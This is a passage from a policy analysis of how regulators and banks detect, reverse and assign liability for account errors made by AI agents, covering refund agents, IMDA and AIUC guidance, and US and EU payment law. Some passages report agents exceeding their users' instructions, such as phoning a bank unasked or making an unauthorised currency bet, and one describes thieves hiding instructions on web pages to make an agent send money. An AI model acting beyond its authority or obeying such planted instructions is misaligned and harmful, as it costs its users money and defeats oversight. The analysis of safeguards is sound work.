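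IMDA likewise applies version control and change management to the agent. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. But it also warns that small modifications can have large effects. A short edit to a prompt can change who receives a refund, and CrowdStrike's outage began with settings that the company treated as routine data. An operator who follows this guidance would do better to judge an edit by its possible effect on accounts than by its length.

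Most of the framework's guidance on accounts applies before the agent acts. One factor in its risk assessment is whether changes are "easily reversed". An agent can reschedule a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but e-mailing an outside party or signing a contract may create obligations that are hard to undo. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as sending communications and making payments.

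Taken literally, this would cover almost everything a refund agent does. The agent from the first section handles 250 changes an hour, so if each approval took one minute, the operator would need more than four people doing nothing else. IMDA recognises that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at this scale, and one of the arrangements it describes requires approval only above a set amount. That is a sensible compromise, but it leaves the operator to notice and correct errors in smaller refunds after they go out, and the framework gives much less guidance on correcting them.

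One of its case studies shows why it matters which actions are called reversible. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its internal IT help desk with an agent. The company sorted requests into three tiers by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
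|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, "fully reversible" | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts | Proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

The Instagram case casts doubt on the case study's claim that mistakes in the first tier cause no lasting damage because every action in it is reversible. Meta could cancel a wrong password reset, but a thief would still know what was in any messages they had read before then. Dayos has a better defence than Meta because its users are employees, whose identity it can presumably check in other ways. But a reset that lets the wrong person into a payroll account may still do lasting harm within minutes.

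The tiers also overlap. Granting an access request normally changes someone's permissions, so the same action could fall in the first or third tier depending on how the employee words the request. The operator would need to classify each action by the change the agent makes, regardless of the ticket's wording.

The AI Act is slightly more relevant to customer accounts because it requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". A bank can reverse a loan refusal by approving the loan, but reversing a decision to make a payment does not recover money that has already left the bank. Payment-dispute law may give the customer another way to recover it.

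AIUC refers most clearly to customer accounts, suggesting that financial firms measure "the time required to detect, contain, reverse, or reconcile erroneous actions". An operator cannot reverse or reconcile those actions by reinstalling old software. But AIUC proposes this measure only as one possible indicator of how exposed a firm is, and does not require firms to make errors reversible.

AIUC also works through a hypothetical case in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. In the example, the firm limits which tools the agent may use, caps the number or value of refunds, keeps records, and has an independent tester try to get past these limits. It then documents the results, the remaining risk and a monitoring threshold. The example doesn't cover recovering the money, or the more difficult case of an authorised refund that is within every limit but goes to the wrong customer.

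The preference for rolling back the agent's version is understandable, because version control works in much the same way for every company that uses software, so a general standard can require it. How to correct a customer's account depends on the business. For example, a shop can reissue a refund, while a clinic may have to find out who acted on a wrong entry in a patient's file. A general standard could still require each operator to describe its method for correcting accounts and show that it works.

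AIUC-1's three failure plans, numbered E001 to E003, could serve this purpose. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, describes the plan for privacy and security breaches, in which a company names accountable owners and sets out how it will notify people and carry out remediation. Remediation might mean closing the security hole, repairing the customers' accounts, or both. If an auditor accepted a plan that only closed the hole, the customers' accounts would stay unrepaired, as they do under the FSB's rollback.

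### How the operator is supposed to notice

IMDA recommends several kinds of alert rather than a time limit. A company might set alerts for attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls, use statistics to find unusual behaviour, or have one agent monitor another. IMDA also recommends giving priority to the riskiest actions, such as updating database records and moving money.

Like trading limits, the simpler alerts would miss many errors in customer accounts, because the actions involved can be permitted and look routine. The Instagram assistant had permission to send reset links, and a refund agent that misreads the policy makes one ordinary tool call per refund.

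Customers can report problems that the alerts miss. IMDA recommends that companies tell users they are dealing with an agent, explain what it can do, and give them a human contact in case it malfunctions. This may do more than any other recommendation in the framework to shorten detection time for a changed address or a stolen account. The victims of the Instagram takeovers who spent hours looking for a person at Meta had no such contact.

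The framework also recommends measuring how long staff take to review an agent's actions, but a short review time may be a bad sign. An employee who approves each refund in two seconds is probably not reading it. A rule that rewarded all fast responses could make this worse, so an operator should measure the time from an error to its discovery separately from the time a reviewer spends on each case.

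According to Open Cybersecurity, AIUC-1 has an optional control, C007, that flags high-risk outputs and sends them to a person "with defined SLA". An SLA, or service-level agreement, is a promised response time, which the company seems to set for itself here. That time can start only once software has flagged the output, so there is no deadline for errors the software fails to flag.

### Why a reporting deadline does not limit detection time

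Lawmakers do set deadlines for reporting incidents. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's resilience act for banks sets deadlines in hours, which also depend on when the firm becomes aware of the incident.

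A regulator therefore hears of an incident, at the latest, after

detection time + reporting deadline

If a company took 44 days to notice a fault, as Meta did, and then had 15 days to report it, it could report as late as day 59 and still comply. Shortening the deadline to 2 days would move the latest report date to day 46. Keeping the 15-day deadline but detecting the fault after one day would move it to day 16, and the company could also stop the errors six weeks sooner.

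A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an error may discourage it from looking for errors. If it searches its logs and finds 300 wrong refunds, it may have to report them, which it could avoid by not searching. Most companies have other reasons to look, including the cost of the refunds, but those reasons are weakest where the customer bears the loss.

Reporting rules can still reveal detection times if they require the dates of both the incident and its discovery. The public knows about the 44 days at Instagram because Maine's breach form has a field for each date. AIUC similarly proposes that financial firms classify each AI incident and near miss by its cause, its consequences, and its "detection channel and time to detection". It defines a near miss as an event that could have become an incident but did not, for example because someone intervened in time.

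Near misses are worth including because they show what quick detection looks like. The records would still be too favourable, since they can contain only errors that somebody has found. If half of all faults came to light after 2 days and the other half after 44, a regulator that examined the records 30 days after collection began would see only the 2-day cases and might conclude that firms were doing well. Drills with planted errors avoid this problem because they also count the errors that nobody finds.

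### What the required tests would find

AIUC-1 sets the firmest schedule for testing. One of its mandatory requirements is that a company appoint outside experts to test its agent's tool calls "at least every 3 months", according to the copy in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*. The testers look for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. The company must also keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence.

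A test like this might have found the flaw behind the Instagram takeovers before Meta released the tool, but it is much less useful for noticing a fault that appears later. If tests are 90 days apart, a bad update is equally likely to arrive on any day between them, and the next test is certain to find it, the fault runs for 45 days on average, about as long as the one at Instagram. The refund agent's bad update would make about 5,400 wrong changes in 45 days, and about 10,800 if it ran for the full 90.

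The quarterly interval between tests matters less if the company also tests every important change before release. Such testing appears to be expected under AIUC-1, since AIUC cites controls for testing and approval before deployment. AIUC also gives the FSB a long list of changes that should prompt a fresh assessment, including a new model, prompt, tool, data source, approval threshold or group of customers. A fault introduced by one of these changes could therefore be found before the next quarterly test. The list also covers changes in the threat environment, so a new method spreading among thieves should prompt a reassessment too, but only once the operator has heard of it.

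Dayos reviews its agent more often. A designated reviewer audits a cross-section of first-tier actions "biweekly", which could mean every two weeks or twice a week. How much the audit finds depends on the sample size, which the case study does not give. If the refund agent's operator checked 200 of the 84,000 changes made in two weeks, it would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one error from an update that made 2% of changes wrong. If the update made only 0.02% wrong, about 17 changes would be wrong, and the chance of seeing at least one would be 4%.

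What the reviewer reads also matters. At Dayos, the agent produces a "reasoning chain" and a confidence score for each action. But IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that a model's written reasoning may not explain what the model did. An agent that has mistaken Ben for Ana will give a sensible account of why Ana deserves a refund. The reviewer would have to open the purchase record to find the mistake.

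AIUC makes the same objection to the FSB draft, which proposes in several places to log a model's reasoning. AIUC would prefer records of the agent's inputs and outputs, the tools it called and their results, the permissions it used, who approved the action and what happened next. An operator also needs these facts to make a repair. IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure.

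IMDA recommends testing whether the agent completes its tasks, follows company policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs, and copes with errors and unusual situations. It also recommends checking the safeguards by attempting forbidden actions. In one case study, the consultancy Knovel tested an internal agent at City Developments, a property company. The testers logged in to accounts with limited access and asked increasingly indirect questions about other departments, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised users, so they could recognise a leak even if the agent never quoted a whole document.

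That is a good test for an irreversible harm, because finding a leak of private information is only useful before the agent has real users. But a test of recovery has to start with a wrong entry already in an account, and none of IMDA's recommended tests does. AIUC's proposals do include recovery in their "pre-deployment and recurring tests", but they do not specify how often to run the tests, or whether a firm can pass by restarting the agent or must correct the accounts.

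Once agents take over routine work, employees may forget how to do it by hand, and the company may then struggle when an agent fails. If nobody at a shop has processed a refund manually for two years, staff correcting 500 refunds will be slow and may make new mistakes. IMDA's framework recommends training and practical experience to keep these skills. Timing a few manual corrections during a recovery drill would show whether employees still have them.

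### Fixed numbers or the operator's own assessment

Rules with fixed numbers are easier to enforce. If a rule requires an operator to act "promptly", the operator and its regulator can dispute what that means after the harm is done. After Knight Capital's loss, for example, the SEC had to decide what "reasonably designed" controls should have included. A number settles part of that dispute in advance. It also lets customers compare companies and helps engineers justify spending on better monitoring.

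Leaving the matter to risk assessment also means trusting operators to judge their own products. Dayos called password resets fully reversible and published its reasoning in a government document as an example to others. A company in a hurry to release an agent has an incentive to reach the same conclusion. Meta might also have rated its recovery tool as low-risk, because it only sent links.

The strongest argument against a single limit on detection time is that the same delay does very different amounts of damage. Suppose the rule allowed 24 hours to detect a fault that makes 2% of account changes wrong.

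| Operator | Changes per hour | Wrong changes in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Small shop | 10 | about 5 |
| The refund agent from the first section | 250 | 120 |
| Large platform | 50,000 | 24,000 |

The limit might be expensive for the shop to meet, since it may have nobody working at night, and far too loose for the platform. It would also be the same for a misspelled name as for an emptied account. Some errors cannot be detected within a day, such as an address that looks normal until a parcel goes missing. An operator that could not meet the limit might define the errors that count so narrowly that it always complied.

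AIUC wants the FSB to list common factors for judging how important an AI system is, including reversibility, while "avoiding universal numerical thresholds". It also presents its measures of exposure, which include the time to detect and reverse errors, as an alternative to a single universal metric. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, and case-by-case assessments would require more assessors. Its argument doesn't depend on that interest, though, and it warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods could create false confidence.

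The two positions could be combined in a rule that requires every operator to set its own numerical limit for each type of action and show in drills that it can meet that limit. The operator could calculate the limit from the harm it is prepared to accept. If the refund agent's operator would tolerate 50 wrong refunds from an update that produces 5 an hour, it has 10 hours to notice the fault and stop the agent. Under the EU's resilience act, each bank already sets its own recovery times, and a two-hour limit applies only to firms that the whole market depends on.

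The regulator would then have to judge whether 50 was a reasonable number, which is still a matter of opinion but much more useful to argue about than the word "promptly". The regulator could set the number itself for actions that break a fixed rule, such as sending a reset link to an unknown address, because software can recognise such actions at once.

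## Agents in bank and card accounts

An online shop that runs its own refund agent can read the agent's log, stop the agent and correct a customer's account. A customer who gives a personal agent access to their bank account has less control, because an AI company runs the agent and the bank holds the money. Payment law, the bank's terms and the method of payment then determine whether anyone notices a wrong payment and gets the money back.

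### What banks found in autumn 2026

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September 2026. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), it can analyse a customer's spending through Plaid, a service that passes bank data to other apps. Some customers instead give an agent their username and password. In late October, Axios reported that large US banks had found such agents in customers' accounts and that some of them seemed to be exceeding their instructions.

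Press reports called this activity "unauthorised", which can mean that the bank had not approved the agent or that the customer had not approved the action. Madison Mills, the Axios reporter, said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that most of the agents were following their users' instructions. One exception she gave was an agent that phoned a bank with a complaint without asking the account holder. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* notes that the Axios report does not establish any financial loss.

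The lack of reported losses is weak evidence that none occurred. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer to the bank and leaves no separate audit trail. The brokerage firm Charles Schwab says it blocks agents trying to move clients' money 10 to 20 times a week, but it can count only the attempts it recognises.

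Several banks are preparing "day after" plans to secure or restore accounts quickly after an AI incident, according to Free Press Journal's *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts*. The article does not mention restoration times or drills.

### How the banks changed their terms

The table combines dates from National Law Review, The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), and Under30CEO's *AI Financial Assistant Risks Shift to You as Banks Rewrite Terms* (2026).

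| Bank | Date in 2026 | Position on outside agents |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Won't let them act inside accounts; terms from January 2027 treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own |
| Bank of America | 14 October | Limits their access while it works out who is liable for their payments |
| Citi | 16 October | Does not permit them to log in; new terms in November make customers responsible for them |
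| PNC | 18 November | New terms make customers responsible |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Allows them at the customer's own risk |

Ally Bank and Citizens sent customers warnings. JPMorgan and Citi still let customers share read-only data through services such as Plaid, so an agent can see a customer's balance but not spend the money.

Citi's new terms are especially broad. The bank treats whatever a customer's agent does as authorised, even if it conflicts with the customer's instructions (Citi, 2026). If the agent leaks the password, Citi also treats the actions of whoever obtains it as authorised. The customer has to monitor the agent, and Citi accepts no obligation to investigate whether the agent had authority. These terms do not apply to Citi's own AI tools.

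Banks already had similar terms for human helpers. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) makes a customer responsible for a delegate's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend". But a delegate has a separate username, and the bank may provide tools to limit what they can do. An agent using the customer's own password has no separate username and is not subject to those limits. Wells Fargo's later summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says the bank may treat an AI tool's requests as if they came directly from the customer.

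### When a payment is unauthorised under US law

The main US protections are the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it. They cover electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases and instant transfers, but not credit card purchases, business accounts or most wire transfers.

Regulation E has a general definition of an unauthorised payment and an important exception:

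1. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it.
2. It is not unauthorised if the customer gave that person the card, password or other means of access. This remains true if the person went beyond the customer's instructions.
3. The exception ends once the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.
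4. The exception does not cover someone who obtained the password by fraud or robbery, so that person's payments are still unauthorised.

The official commentary on the rule gives a family member or co-worker as an example of someone who might exceed their authority. It is less clear how the exception applies to software. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so an agent is not one. A bank could argue that the customer gave the password to the company running the agent, which is an organisation. It could also argue that the agent is a tool, like a web browser, and that the customer therefore started the payment. If the agent makes a mistake, the customer probably loses under either argument.

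The agent's developer might have duties of its own. Regulation E can apply to a company that issues customers a means of access to their bank accounts without having an agreement with the bank. It is unsettled whether this includes agent developers, and the answer may depend on whether the developer issues a new credential or only stores the customer's existing password.

### Deadlines and the bank's investigation

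A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that their card or password is missing is liable for at most $50 of the unauthorised payments made before the bank was told. If they take longer, the limit rises to $500.

A separate deadline gives the customer 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report any unauthorised payment on it. After that, they can be liable without limit for further unauthorised payments if the bank shows that a timely report would have prevented them. Courts and banks must allow more time for good reasons such as a stay in hospital.

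Suppose a thief takes $100 a week, and on 31 March the bank sends the first statement that shows a theft. The 60 days end on 30 May. If the customer notices and reports the thefts on 1 August, they may have to bear the $900 stolen in the nine weeks since 30 May, plus up to $50 of the earlier losses.

Unlike the incident-reporting deadlines for companies, this deadline can expire before anyone has noticed the error, so in effect it limits the customer's detection time. The bank itself has no comparable deadline for noticing the thefts.

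The bank has 10 business days to investigate an error that a customer reports in time. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the disputed money to the account within those 10 business days, although it may hold back $50 in some cases. The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for debit card purchases at a point of sale, payments started abroad and new accounts. The bank must correct a confirmed error within one business day. If it finds no error, it must explain its findings and can take the credit back, possibly after the customer has had the money for several weeks.

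### Three errors by a customer's agent

Suppose a customer gives an agent her password and asks it to send $900 in rent to her landlord, but the agent chooses another contact with the same surname. The payment is probably authorised under Regulation E's exception for people the customer has given access to her account. Regulation E also requires the bank to correct an "incorrect" transfer, but that most naturally means one that differs from the instruction the bank received. Here the bank followed the agent's mistaken instruction, so the customer would have to seek the money from the recipient or the AI company.

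If the agent buys a $300 printer when she asked for $30 of ink, Regulation E is unlikely to help either. She gave the agent the power to buy, and the seller delivered what it ordered. Her practical remedy is the shop's returns policy. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* gives a hypothetical case that could do more damage, in which an agent finds a credit card at its limit and moves money from another account to complete a purchase. The customer would have to reverse both the purchase and the transfer, and might already have missed another bill.

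Hijacking is harder to classify. If a thief steals a customer's password from the AI company and logs in, the customer has a strong argument that the payments are unauthorised, because she never gave the thief access. But a thief could also hide instructions on a web page that cause the agent to send the money. The bank could then argue that the agent she gave access to started the payment and exceeded its authority. She could answer that the thief started it, using access obtained by fraud. It is unclear under Regulation E which argument is correct.

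The uncertainty also worries banks. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned in January that banks might "unwittingly" underwrite agents' mistakes. According to the Bank Policy Institute (2026), Representative Bill Foster asked at a House hearing in June whether there was enough legal certainty about payments that go wrong because an agent did something unauthorised.

### What the banks' terms cannot override

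A contract cannot waive the rights that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives consumers. In a dispute over liability, the bank must prove that the payment was authorised. Under the commentary on Regulation E, a bank cannot increase a customer's liability because the customer was negligent, for example by writing a PIN on a card.

Citi's treatment of leaked passwords therefore looks legally weak. If a payment is unauthorised under Regulation E, Citi cannot make it authorised by contract, and it must investigate a timely report regardless of its terms. The terms partly reflect this, since the sentence that makes customers responsible for an agent's errors has an exception for "applicable law", but the sentence on leaked passwords does not. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) also notes that such warnings do not automatically override federal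 consumer protection law.

The new terms may change little for an agent's own mistakes, because Regulation E already seems to leave those losses with the customer. The terms' main effect could be to discourage reporting. A customer who reads that they are responsible even for a hack may not bother to tell the bank about one, and the bank would then lose one of its few ways of discovering a compromised agent.

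### How European law differs

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, gives customers more time. They must report an unauthorised payment without undue delay once they know of it, and no later than 13 months after the money left the account. The bank must normally refund the payment by the end of the next business day and investigate afterwards, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. In November 2025, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on rules to replace the directive.

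In the example of weekly thefts, a European customer who reported them on 1 August would usually bear at most €50 rather than $950. But customers who were grossly negligent with their passwords may have to bear the whole loss, and a bank could argue that giving a password to an unapproved agent was grossly negligent. American customers have less time to notice a theft, but their carelessness does not increase their liability.

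The directive does allow a licensed outside company, called a payment initiation service, to send payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer, then recovers the money from the service if the service was at fault. This arrangement does not cover an agent that only has the customer's password.

European law is also unsettled on payments an agent makes by mistake. The directive requires the customer's consent, and a record that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove it. The customer could say she never consented to pay the wrong landlord, and the bank could reply that she let the agent consent for her. If the agent entered the wrong account number, the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money but does not have to repay it.

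Two European checks could prevent the mistake. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number before a transfer in euros and warn of a mismatch. Most online payments also require a second proof of identity tied to the amount and the recipient. The customer has a chance to notice the wrong name if the approval appears on her phone, but not if the agent can read the warning and approve the payment itself.

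EU consumer law is more useful than payment law for a wrong purchase, because it lets customers return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. The right does not cover made-to-order goods or hotel bookings for particular dates, so an agent that booked the wrong night could still cost its user the full price.

### Why the payment method matters

A bank can restore a customer's balance by recovering the money from the recipient or by paying the customer out of its own funds. The method of payment mainly determines whether the bank can recover the money.

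| Method | How the money comes back | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The card issuer reverses the charge through the card network, and the seller can contest it | US law gives 60 days from the statement for billing errors; network rules often allow about 120 days |
| US bank debit | The customer's bank returns an unauthorised debit to the bank that collected it | About 60 days |
| EU direct debit | The bank refunds the customer on request | 8 weeks without a reason, or 13 months if unauthorised |
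| Instant transfer | The bank asks for the money back, and the recipient usually has to agree | No guaranteed period; the transfer is final within seconds |

A chargeback, the reversal of a card payment, works well if the seller never delivers or sends something other than what the agent ordered. It is much less useful if the agent ordered the wrong thing, because the seller delivered what was ordered. US law separately limits a cardholder's liability for a thief's use of a credit card to $50, but the issuer could still argue that a cardholder who gave an agent the card had authorised the agent's purchases.

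Bank debits allow more time because the payee collects the money, so the customer's bank can send the debit back. With an instant transfer, the customer's bank sends the money to the recipient, who can withdraw it at once. In the EU, the transfer takes no more than 10 seconds, so even a detection time of one minute would be too slow to stop it.

Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) compares agents to Zelle, an American service for instant payments between people. Fraudsters exploited Zelle's speed and irreversibility, and banks, regulators and customers then spent years arguing over who was responsible. If an instant transfer counts as unauthorised under Regulation E, the bank must repay the customer even though it cannot recover the money. When an agent makes an honest mistake, the customer may be unable to reverse the transfer or get repaid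 by the bank.

### American Express and financial guarantees

Some companies might cover agents' mistakes even if the law does not require it. Kiplinger names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI, but does not list the conditions. A cardholder would need to know which agents the promise covers, how to prove that the agent misunderstood, and how soon to report the mistake. The promise could be valuable because ordinary chargeback rules are weakest when the seller delivered what the agent ordered.

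American Express also has an approved connection to Muse. In a post quoted by The Blaze (2026), David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, praised it for letting users grant, limit and revoke access. An approved connection could make mistaken purchases easier to investigate, because the card company would know which purchases the agent made. The company would still need a record of what the customer had asked for.

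*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, an April 2026 proposal that would extend such guarantees to many kinds of task. It was written by researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies, Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs. They argue that safety training can make failures less likely but cannot guarantee that users will get their money back. They call this the "guarantee gap".

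The standard has three kinds of financial protection. For a task such as writing a report, an escrow account holds the agent's fee until someone has verified the work. If the agent needs access to the user's money, its provider must first post collateral. An outside underwriter can also agree, for a premium, to repay the user if the agent fails. The payout offsets the damage without undoing it, as a compensating action does in software.

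In Fortune's example, a user asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, and the agent loses it all on an unauthorised bet. Returning a $20 fee from escrow would cover little of the loss, so the user would depend on the collateral or the underwriter. If such a loss happens once in 1,000 tasks, the expected cost is $10 a task, and the premium must be higher than that to cover the underwriter's expenses. If it happens once in 100 tasks, the expected cost is $100 a task.

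Underwriters would need a lot of data to know which price was right. Even after 1,000 tasks without a loss, they could be 95% confident only that the loss rate was below about 0.3%, or $30 a task. A bad update could also cause the same mistake for thousands of users at once. Insurance pools work best when losses are independent, so the underwriter would need enough reserves to cover many simultaneous losses, as well as an accurate estimate of the average loss. The researchers expect pricing the risk to be the main difficulty.

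Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research told Fortune that the standard makes user protection "deterministic, not probabilistic". That is true only if the failure qualifies under the claims process and the guarantor can pay. Someone also has to notice the loss before filing a claim, so a guarantee can replace reversal but does not shorten detection time.

### Who should bear the loss

The banks have a reasonable case for refusing responsibility. They did not choose or test the customer's agent, and they cannot see what the customer told it to do. If the customer gives the agent a password, the bank may be unable to stop the agent without locking the customer out too. If banks had to pay for every misunderstanding between a customer and an agent, AI companies would also have less reason to prevent those misunderstandings.

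Banks also have a commercial motive to keep agents from moving money. An agent could automatically move savings from an account paying almost no interest to one with a better rate. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, according to an estimate by the investment firm Apollo, reported in The Paypers. This motive is a reason to ask whether a complete ban on agents moving money is necessary, though it doesn't make the security concerns false.

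The argument for protecting customers is that they are poorly placed to do the monitoring that Citi assigns to them. An agent might make 50 payments while someone reads one alert, and many people check their accounts only occasionally. A bank can compare activity across millions of accounts and may notice that many customers have started paying the same unfamiliar recipient. Customers are also unlikely to be better than companies at testing agents, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Mother Jones that "very few deployers of AI know how to test that AI well".

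The AI company may be best able to notice some mistakes, because it can compare the customer's request with the agent's actions. It is not a party to the bank's contract, so that contract cannot require it to pay. A separate agreement could require the company to keep records of the request and the actions, warn the bank of faults and contribute to refunds. Bank of America says it is working with agent providers so that customers do not lose track of money an agent has moved.

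Giving an agent its own restricted access would help with detection and containment. The bank could label the agent's payments in its records, limit their size and revoke the agent's access without changing the customer's password. US regulators are reconsidering an open-banking rule that might provide such access. The 2024 version would have required banks to share data with authorised third parties, but a court blocked its enforcement. In August 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review, and National Law Review expects the final version to influence how banks treat agents.

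Customers can limit their losses by giving an agent a separate account with a small balance, as Kiplinger recommends. The investment app Robinhood offers agent accounts with isolated funds, spending limits and a kill switch, but the customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. If the account holds $300 and cannot draw on other funds or credit, the agent can lose no more than $300, even if nobody notices the loss for a month.
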